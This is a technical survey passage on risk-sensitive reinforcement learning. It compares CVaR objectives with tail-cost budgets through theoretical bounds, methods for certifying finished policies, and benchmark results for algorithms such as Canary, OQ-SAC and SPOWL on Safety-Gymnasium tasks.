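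*Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) covers problems with too many states to count, provided that a small number $d$ of hidden features determines the transitions. It proves a regret bound of order $H^3Ad^2\sqrt K/\alpha$, which no longer depends directly on the number of states but still has the factor of $1/\alpha$.

Nested CVaR can be much harder to learn. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs a problem in which regret is at least of order $\sqrt{AK/\alpha^{H-1}}$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $H=10$ steps, $1/\alpha^{H-1}$ is a billion. Applying CVaR at every step can give great weight to a state that the agent almost never reaches, and the agent has to reach it many times to learn what to do there.

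### The CVaR of regret

*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) applies CVaR to regret. An algorithm learns for $K$ episodes in a randomly drawn environment, and its regret is the total mean return it loses compared with the best policy. The CVaR is the average regret over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of these learning runs.

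This measures the risk that learning goes badly, while the CVaR of return measures the risk that an episode goes badly. Suppose that in every run a delivery robot quickly learns the route with the best mean return, but falls down a staircase on one trip in a thousand. Regret here counts only mean return, so the robot's regret is low even in the worst runs, although the tail of its returns is very poor.

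The tail of regret also takes less data to control. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, Bongole and colleagues prove an upper bound whose main term is $H\sqrt{SAK}\log(1/\alpha)$, ignoring other logarithms. For a family of problems with three states, they prove a lower bound of order $H\sqrt{AK\log(1/4\alpha)}$ for large $K$ and $\alpha$ below a quarter. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises this lower bound by a factor of about 2.5, while the $\sqrt{1/\alpha}$ in the regret for the CVaR objective rises tenfold.

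### Why errors matter more in a constraint

Suppose an agent estimates the CVaR of return of every policy with an error of at most $e$. If it picks the policy with the highest estimate, that policy's true CVaR is at most $2e$ below that of the best policy.

With a tail budget, a small error can lead a developer to certify an unsafe policy. Suppose the budget is 25, a policy's true CVaR of cost is 30, and the estimate has a standard error of 4. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimate falls within the budget about 10% of the time. If the developer tests ten such policies separately, at least one passes about two-thirds of the time. Training makes this worse because it favours policies with a high return and an estimated CVaR within the budget, and so tends to select policies whose estimates are too low. A CVaR objective has the same problem if the developer uses the estimated CVaR to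 decide whether a policy is safe to deploy.

For limits on mean cost, Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate the price of avoiding such violations. If the final policy may lose up to $\varepsilon$ of return and exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, their algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, as many as without a constraint. If the policy may not exceed the budget at all, it needs about

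$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

episodes, where $\zeta$ is the gap between the budget and the lowest mean cost that any policy can reach. With 100 steps and a gap of 10, ruling out violations takes a hundred times as many episodes.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable bound for a limit on the CVaR of whole-episode cost. Such a bound seems achievable, since fixing the threshold $s$ turns the tail budget $d$ into a limit of $\alpha(d-s)$ on mean excess. A gap of $\zeta$ in CVaR then becomes a gap of only $\alpha\zeta$ in mean excess, which would multiply the number of episodes in Liu and colleagues' formula by $1/\alpha^2$. A proof that uses the small variance of the excess, as Chen's does for the objective, might reduce this factor.

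The closest result for whole episodes limits the probability of exceeding a cost budget. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, keep track of the remaining budget and calculate the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with the data. They estimate each transition once and use the same estimates to check every policy, so they don't need separate test data for each one. The number of sampled transitions is of order

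$$\frac{SA}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{1}{\rho^2}\right),$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithms. The first term is the cost of finding a policy with a good return. The second is the cost of certifying safety near the limit. The return has to match only the best policy whose violation probability is below the limit by a margin of $\rho$, and halving this margin quadruples the second term. If no policy passes the check, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of a policy.

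These guarantees rely on the strong assumptions that the agent can sample any action in any state, that each action has only a few possible outcomes, and that a planner can solve the constrained problem. Like any limit on VaR, the constraint also doesn't account for how large the violations are.

Researchers have studied CVaR limits in bandits, where each episode has a single decision. In *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (2020), the agent looks for the option with the lowest mean cost among those with an acceptable CVaR. It also reports whether any option is acceptable, and the paper bounds the probability that this report is wrong. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) proves tighter regret bounds in some cases when costs are normally distributed. Both papers apply the limit to each option separately, so neither addresses how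 risk accumulates over an episode.

### Certifying a finished policy

A developer who only wants to check one finished policy can run fresh test episodes and calculate an upper confidence bound on its CVaR of cost. This requires a known upper limit $M$ on the cost of an episode. Without one, no number of test episodes is enough, because a disaster too rare to appear in the test could have an arbitrarily high cost.

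Suppose all $N$ test episodes have zero cost. Then, with 95% confidence, the probability $q$ of a positive cost is at most about $3/N$. If an episode can cost at most $M$, the CVaR is at most $qM/\alpha$ when $q$ is below $\alpha$. In Safety-Gymnasium's running tasks, $M$ is 1,000. Certifying a CVaR budget of 25 at $\alpha=0.1$ then requires $q$ to be at most 0.25%, which takes about 1,200 test episodes, all with zero cost. At $\alpha=0.01$, it takes about 12,000. If the developer can reliably stop the robot once an episode's cost reaches 100, $M$ falls to 100, and about 120 zero-cost episodes are enough at $\alpha=0.1$.

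When some episodes do have a cost, the developer can choose a threshold $s$ before the test and use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Any threshold gives an upper bound on CVaR, so only the mean excess is uncertain. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of limited quantities, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le s+\frac1\alpha\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i-s)^+ +(M-s)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}\right].$$

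The last term allows for an unlucky sample. With $M=1{,}000$, $s=23$, $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 episodes, it adds 378 to the bound at 95% confidence, which makes the bound useless for a budget of 25. Bernstein's inequality gives a much smaller allowance when the excess has a low variance. If the developer knew that this variance was 19, as in the exponential example, the allowance would be about 13. In practice, the developer has to estimate the variance too, which makes the allowance larger.

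Wang and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality for the same reason. For returns between 0 and 1, the shortfall below the true quantile has a variance of at most $\alpha$. Their allowance for error in CVaR is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\alpha N}}+\frac{L}{\alpha N},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor that depends on the required confidence. The second term is necessary when returns are discrete. This particular allowance keeps the agent optimistic while it explores, but they also prove a bound on the error of an estimated CVaR for any quantity with known limits.

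A developer who tests several policies also has to divide the permitted chance of error among them. For 95% confidence in all the results from ten policies, each test needs 99.5% confidence.

### Bounding the tail with the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating the tail directly. Their algorithm, Canary, aims to keep the probability that an episode's cost exceeds $d$ at or below $\alpha$, which is a limit on VaR. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ below $d$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

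$$P(C\ge d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\alpha$ when

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac1\alpha-1}\le d.$$

At $\alpha=0.02$ the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The left-hand side is the highest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and standard deviation can have, so a policy that satisfies the inequality also meets a tail budget of $d$. For the policy with a cost of 100 in a tenth of episodes, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The bound equals the CVaR of 100 at $\alpha=0.1$, but it rises to 220 at $\alpha=0.02$, where the CVaR is still 100.

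Tangri and Calliess argue that other methods become unreliable when violations are rare, because too few episodes are informative. Suppose a batch has 100 episodes, $\alpha$ is 0.02, and the policy incurs some cost in every episode but exceeds the limit in 1% of them. On average, one episode contributes to an estimate that counts violations, two contribute to the excess in the CVaR formula, and all 100 contribute to the mean and variance. They prove that the variance of each estimate, relative to the square of its true value, is inversely proportional to the average number of episodes that contribute to it. Canary's advantage shrinks as the share of episodes with any cost falls, and it disappears once that share is at most $\alpha$.

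The argument is weaker for rare disasters that are far worse than ordinary violations. If one episode in a thousand costs 3,000 and the rest cost 10, the CVaR at $\alpha=0.02$ is about 160. But 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no disaster, so their estimated standard deviation is 0 and the Cantelli bound is only 10. The proof assumes that the spread of squared costs, relative to their average, stays below a fixed constant, which would have to be very large in this example.

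Canary extends CPO, a trust-region method for limits on mean cost, and adds the running cost to the agent's state. If the total so far is $y$, another cost of $c$ raises the squared total by $c^2+2yc$, so the algorithm can treat the squared total as a sum of per-step costs. Tangri and Calliess also bound how far an update can violate the Cantelli constraint, but the bound becomes infinite without discounting, and they don't discount costs in their experiments.

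The experiments covered three tasks: a walking robot with a limited battery, a robot that has to avoid hazards, and a small icy grid. All used $\alpha=0.02$, with 30 training runs per method. The next table gives averages over the second half of training. A run counts as safe if its average violation probability was at most 2%. In this comparison, CPO limits the frequency of violations, and CVaR-CPO limits the CVaR of cost.

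| Task | Method | Violation probability | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Battery | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Battery | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Hazards | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Hazards | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Icy grid | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
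| Icy grid | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary was the most reliable method overall, but CVaR-CPO had as many safe runs as Canary in the hazard task. Canary's violation probability also varied least during the second half of training. The results don't include the CVaR of cost, so they can't show directly whether Canary would meet a tail budget.

The Cantelli guarantee doesn't fully explain these results either. In the battery and hazard tasks, every run of Canary ended in violation of its own Cantelli constraint. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations from the limit in the battery task and 5.0 in the hazard task, below the required 7. At those distances, the inequality guarantees a violation probability of at most 2.6% and 3.8%, respectively. The actual rates were lower because the cost distributions were not the worst case. The costs were not normally distributed either, as a normal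 distribution would have predicted violation rates about two million times too low in the battery task and 30,000 times too low in the hazard task.

This caution lowers the reward. Canary earned less than CPO and CVaR-CPO in every task, although its difference from CVaR-CPO in the hazard task was within the variation between runs. An unconstrained agent earned 1,321 in the battery task, compared with Canary's 81, but exceeded the limit in 69% of episodes. When Tangri and Calliess varied the permitted violation probability on the icy grid, Canary's actual violation rate settled at between a quarter and a half of the permitted level. Canary therefore lost more reward than was necessary to meet the limit on VaR, but a looser method would need a more accurate estimate of the tail to recover that reward safely.

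## What happens to performance when a tail budget is enforced?

A tail budget lowers the mean return if the safest ways of doing a task are slower or less reliable than the risky ones. An agent can also lose return because its learning algorithm fails to find the best safe policy. Tetteh and Fleming measured both return and tail cost on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Running robots lost little return, but robots navigating among hazards lost nearly all of theirs without becoming safe.

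### Tails under a limit on mean cost

After training, each agent ran 100 test episodes of up to 1,000 steps with its exploration noise switched off. Navigation tasks had a new random layout in every episode. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its ten costliest episodes have an average cost of at most 25, which is also the usual budget for mean cost.

They first tested five standard algorithms that limit the mean cost, including TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, which both restrict how far each update can move the policy. In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. PointGoal2 has more obstacles, and in PointButton1 the robot presses buttons while obstacles move around it.

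| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
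| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO had a mean cost within the budget, and the worst tenth of its episodes accounted for about 14 of its mean cost of 19. In the other eight rows, the algorithms failed even to keep the mean cost within the budget, which is the easier problem they were designed to solve.

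Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, looked for the same hidden risk in 175 training runs, covering seven methods and five tasks. In 18 of those runs, the final policy's mean cost was within the budget but its tail cost exceeded it. The tail estimates are rough because each one comes from the single costliest of only 20 test episodes.

### Four ways to tighten the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

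- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A critic predicts the worst violation ahead. In the main version, the agent maximises return where the critic considers the state safe, and minimises the predicted violation elsewhere.
- **Budget as state (4 runs).** The agent observes its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The Lagrange multiplier responds to the tail of the last ten training episodes, or to their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The critic still predicts only the mean cost.
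- **Quantile critic (9 runs).** The critic predicts 32 quantiles of the cost-to-go, and the agent avoids actions with a high predicted tail. The multiplier again follows the tail of whole episodes.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost increased, the return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings where the multiplier was near zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over the budget. On PointButton1, the return stayed near zero at every setting, and tail costs were between 200 and 420.

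The tail-driven multiplier is a weaker test of a tail constraint than its name suggests. With ten episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, the estimated CVaR is the cost of the worst episode, so one unlucky episode can raise the penalty sharply. That penalty is then applied to mean predicted cost, so the method constrains the mean, using a penalty weight that varies erratically. The quantile critic avoids the reliance on mean cost, but it performed no better.

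Each run used a different configuration and only one random seed. Comparable test results exist for 17 policies on PointGoal1, including an unconstrained one. The other runs have only training records. However, four quite different methods all failed, so a single bad setting probably doesn't explain the failures.

### Running robots can be safe and fast

Tetteh and Fleming's agent, OQ-SAC, combines ORAC's optimistic exploration with critics that predict quantiles of the cost-to-go. It maximises predicted return minus a penalty on the worst quarter of predicted costs. Costly steps are overrepresented in its training data.

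OQ-SAC uses a penalty weight set by hand for each task, because an adjustable multiplier was unstable in a trial with a four-legged robot. It therefore solves a weighted-sum problem instead of enforcing a budget, and the limit of 25 is used only to choose the weight and test the policy.

The next table gives each method's mean return, followed by its tail cost. Each entry comes from three training runs, except OQ-SAC on Walker2d, which had five. In the first four tasks, a robot runs under a speed limit. In PointPush1 a robot has to push a box, and in CarButton1 a wheeled robot has to press a button.

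| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 | 5.5 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 397 | −2.6 / 245 | 7.0 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 468 | −0.3 / 331 | 4.0 / 419 |
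| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 204 | 0.0 / 76 | 0.6 / 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a tail cost of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC's return was 9% below PPO-Lagrangian's, which broke the speed limit in more than half of all steps. This small loss makes sense because a robot can obey a speed limit by running slightly slower.

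Other methods also succeeded with running robots. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only mean cost, was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d and had a higher return than OQ-SAC on Ant. WCSAC was tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a return of 2,756. It was also safe on Ant, but with a return of −683, and its tail cost on Hopper was 180. OQ-SAC without optimistic exploration remained safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested it.

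No method was tail-safe on any navigation task. The clearest example of a misleading mean cost is PointPush1, where OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 but a tail cost of 204. Almost all of its cost came from a tenth of its episodes.

### Are safe, successful episodes the explanation?

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail can be controlled when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. They examined 200 episodes for each of several OQ-SAC policies. Every episode on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of those on Walker2d stayed within the budget, and the median returns of these safe episodes were 2,931 and 2,962 respectively. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return.

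This pattern is useful for diagnosis, but it follows largely from the definition of tail safety. If the ten costliest of 100 episodes average at most 25, at least 91 episodes must cost no more than 25. If the mean return is also high, most of that return will normally come from those episodes. Frequent safe and successful episodes are therefore part of the definition of success, so they do not explain why one agent succeeds and another does not.

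Frequent safe episodes are also not enough to meet a tail budget. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, training OQ-SAC once for each number with the same penalty weight.

| Hazards | Mean return | Episodes within budget | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

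With two hazards, 94 episodes stayed within the budget, but the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a tail cost of 116. The agent also earned nothing, although it did well with four hazards. The task should not be harder with two hazards than with four, so training probably failed in this run.

Apart from that run, the tail cost rose with the number of hazards, which fits the idea that crowded tasks are harder to make safe. But the test cannot show where safety becomes impossible, because Tetteh and Fleming did not vary the penalty weight in this test. The weight was 0.06, so the penalty for a step in a hazard was about equal to the reward from two average steps. On HalfCheetah, the penalty for one step over the speed limit was about equal to nine steps of reward. A higher weight might have made the one-hazard agent safe.

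The comparison between running and navigation has a similar weakness. All the running tasks and none of the navigation tasks have safe, successful policies, but the two groups also differ in their rewards, observations, sources of cost and random layouts, so the results cannot show which difference is responsible. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge this, along with the small number of training runs and the fixed multipliers.

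### An impossible budget or a weak learner?

The budget is achievable in at least some of the navigation tasks. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDreamer* that Safety-Gymnasium agents start in a safe place, so an agent can avoid all cost by standing still. Moving obstacles might make this less reliable in the button tasks. On PointGoal1, a policy with almost no return and a tail cost of 130 is clearly worse than doing nothing. An algorithm that produces such a policy has failed to learn, even if combining safety with a high return is difficult.

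*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports results on PointGoal1 suggesting that a policy can be tail-safe and also do the task well. The paper's agent, SPOWL, learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate short sequences of actions. It carries out a planned action only if the action's predicted reward is no lower, and its predicted cost no higher, than those of the action the agent's ordinary policy would take.

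Latyshev and colleagues report only mean costs, but these put an upper limit on the tail. Costs cannot be negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can contribute at most the whole mean. The general bound, which Keswani and colleagues also state, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\frac{E[C]}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, the tail cost is at most ten times the mean cost. The last column of the next table gives the highest return of any standard method in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, followed by that method's tail cost.

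| Task | SPOWL return | SPOWL mean cost | Highest possible tail cost | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 15 | 25.7 / 110 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.6 / 396 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 48 | 7.9 / 350 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 54 | 11.1 / 246 |

On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SPOWL's average tail cost must be within the budget if the reported means are accurate. Individual training runs may still exceed it, especially on PointPush1, where the mean cost varied widely. For the other two tasks, the bound is too loose to show whether the average tail cost is within the budget. On PointGoal2, SafeDreamer had zero cost and a return of 5.2 in Latyshev and colleagues' tests. OQ-SAC had a slightly lower return, with a tail cost of 358.

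The two sets of experiments differ in training length, as SPOWL trained for five million steps, five times as many as Tetteh and Fleming's agents. Also, a disaster too rare to occur in the test episodes would not affect the reported mean. But the PointGoal1 tasks appear comparable, since an unconstrained agent in Latyshev and colleagues' tests had a return of 27.5 and a mean cost of 52, close to the SAC-Lagrangian results above. The layout also leaves plenty of room. According to *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), the standard version has eight hazards with a radius of 0.2 metres in a three-by-three-metre area, so they cover only about 11% of the floor.

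The failure on PointGoal1 is therefore more likely to come from weak learning or too little training than from an impossible budget. Latyshev and colleagues also observed how a strict limit can prevent learning. When they gave a planner a fixed cost limit, it rejected most plans at first because its policy was still unsafe and it predicted high costs. It explored little and improved only after its predictions fell below the limit. SPOWL avoids this by comparing each plan with the current policy's predicted cost, so the limit becomes stricter as the policy improves. In McCarthy and colleagues' guarded maze, the WCSAC agents that took neither route were a simpler case of the same problem, because a safe route to the goal was known to exist.

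### A tail budget or a stricter mean budget?

The bound on CVaR also gives a simple alternative to a tail constraint. Limiting the mean cost to $\alpha d$, or 2.5 in these tasks, guarantees a tail cost of at most 25. SPOWL uses a stricter limit of 0.1 on the mean predicted cost-to-go and does not estimate the tail.

A looser mean limit may be enough, depending on how unevenly costs are spread. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests of OQ-SAC and SAC-Lagrangian, the tail cost was between four and ten times the mean. If that ratio stayed the same as the agent became safer, a tail budget of 25 would correspond to a mean limit between 2.5 and about 6. But the ratio may change during training, so a developer would have to check the tail cost afterwards.

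Stricter limits on mean cost made some agents tail-safe on running robots. On HalfCheetah, Tetteh and Fleming found that SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe with a limit of 10, with a return of 1,693, but PPO-Lagrangian was not tail-safe at any of the three limits they tried. On Hopper, a limit of 5 made both methods tail-safe, with returns of 1,000 for SAC-Lagrangian and 1,319 for PPO-Lagrangian, compared with 877 for OQ-SAC. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences in return mean little.

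A better-controlled comparison changes only the penalty in OQ-SAC. When the agent penalised the mean predicted cost instead of the worst quarter, it was still tail-safe in all three runs on both tasks. Its return on Hopper was 1,246, compared with 877 for the original version. Its return on HalfCheetah was 2,948, although it had twice as much training there. Penalising the tail therefore brought no visible benefit. But the penalty weights were high enough to remove almost all cost, and an agent that hardly ever breaks the speed limit has mean and tail costs close to zero.

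In navigation, stricter limits on mean cost had mixed results. Latyshev and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on seven tasks with limits of 25 and 2. The stricter limit lowered the return in six tasks and left it at zero in the other. It also raised the mean cost in three tasks, for example from 24.2 to 33.5 on PointPush1. Where it did bring the mean cost below 2, the agent earned almost no return. A stricter limit does not help if the algorithm cannot find policies that satisfy it.

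Hou and colleagues compared mean and tail methods under an artificial cost that combined a small penalty for large actions with an occasional spike. On their goal task, a version of PPO that gives extra weight to high-cost episodes had a return of 17.1 and a tail cost per step of 0.05, compared with 18.8 and 2.01 for PPO-Lagrangian. But its mean cost was also far lower (0.02 versus 1.46), so the extra weight seems to have worked mainly as a stronger penalty on all cost. On Hopper, the same method had a return of 607, compared with 3,498 for PPO-Lagrangian. The methods came from different implementations that the researchers had not tuned to the same level of risk, so these gaps do not reflect the tail constraint alone.

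Their own method, BCPPO, limits the mean cost and adds a penalty for actions on which five cost critics disagree. On the goal task, it had a return of 17.4 and a tail cost of 0.17. No competing method had both a higher average return and a lower average tail cost in any of the five tasks. This is further evidence that an agent can reduce its tail cost without a constraint on CVaR. However, disagreement between critics shows where the agent lacks data, so it would not reveal a danger that all the critics had learned to predict equally well.

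A tail budget should do better than a strict mean limit when every successful policy has some routine cost, as with the earlier robot that exceeded a speed limit for 20 steps in every episode. None of these experiments was designed to include such a case, so although they show that strict mean limits can produce safe tails, they don't show how much return a tail constraint could preserve.

### The missing comparison

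No published experiment appears to train some agents with a CVaR objective and others with a CVaR constraint on the same task under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues' framework allows CVaR in the objective, the constraint or both, but their main experiments use it only in the constraint. Chow and colleagues compared their constrained agents with several others, but not with one that minimised CVaR.

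Greenberg and colleagues used a CVaR objective in the guarded maze, while McCarthy and colleagues used a CVaR constraint. The two studies also used different payments and algorithms, so comparing their success rates would not show whether the objective or the constraint works better.

A fair test would give all agents the same learning algorithm, amount of training and information about past reward and cost. One group would maximise the CVaR of return after subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. A second would maximise mean return under a tail budget, and a third would maximise it under a limit on mean cost. Researchers would vary the cost weight and both limits, then compare mean returns at equal tail costs. They would also need to report the CVaR of return before costs are subtracted, since an agent could keep costs low but still earn very low returns in some episodes.

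The task should include rare accidents, routine costs that distinguish the tail budget from the mean limit, and rare harmless failures that distinguish the tail of return from the tail of cost. A version small enough to solve exactly should come first. Differences between the exact solutions would be due to the form of the problem, while any gap between an exact solution and a trained agent would measure how much the algorithm had failed to learn. Repeating the comparison on PointGoal1, with a learner as strong as SPOWL and at least 1,000 test episodes per policy, would show whether those differences still matter with neural networks.
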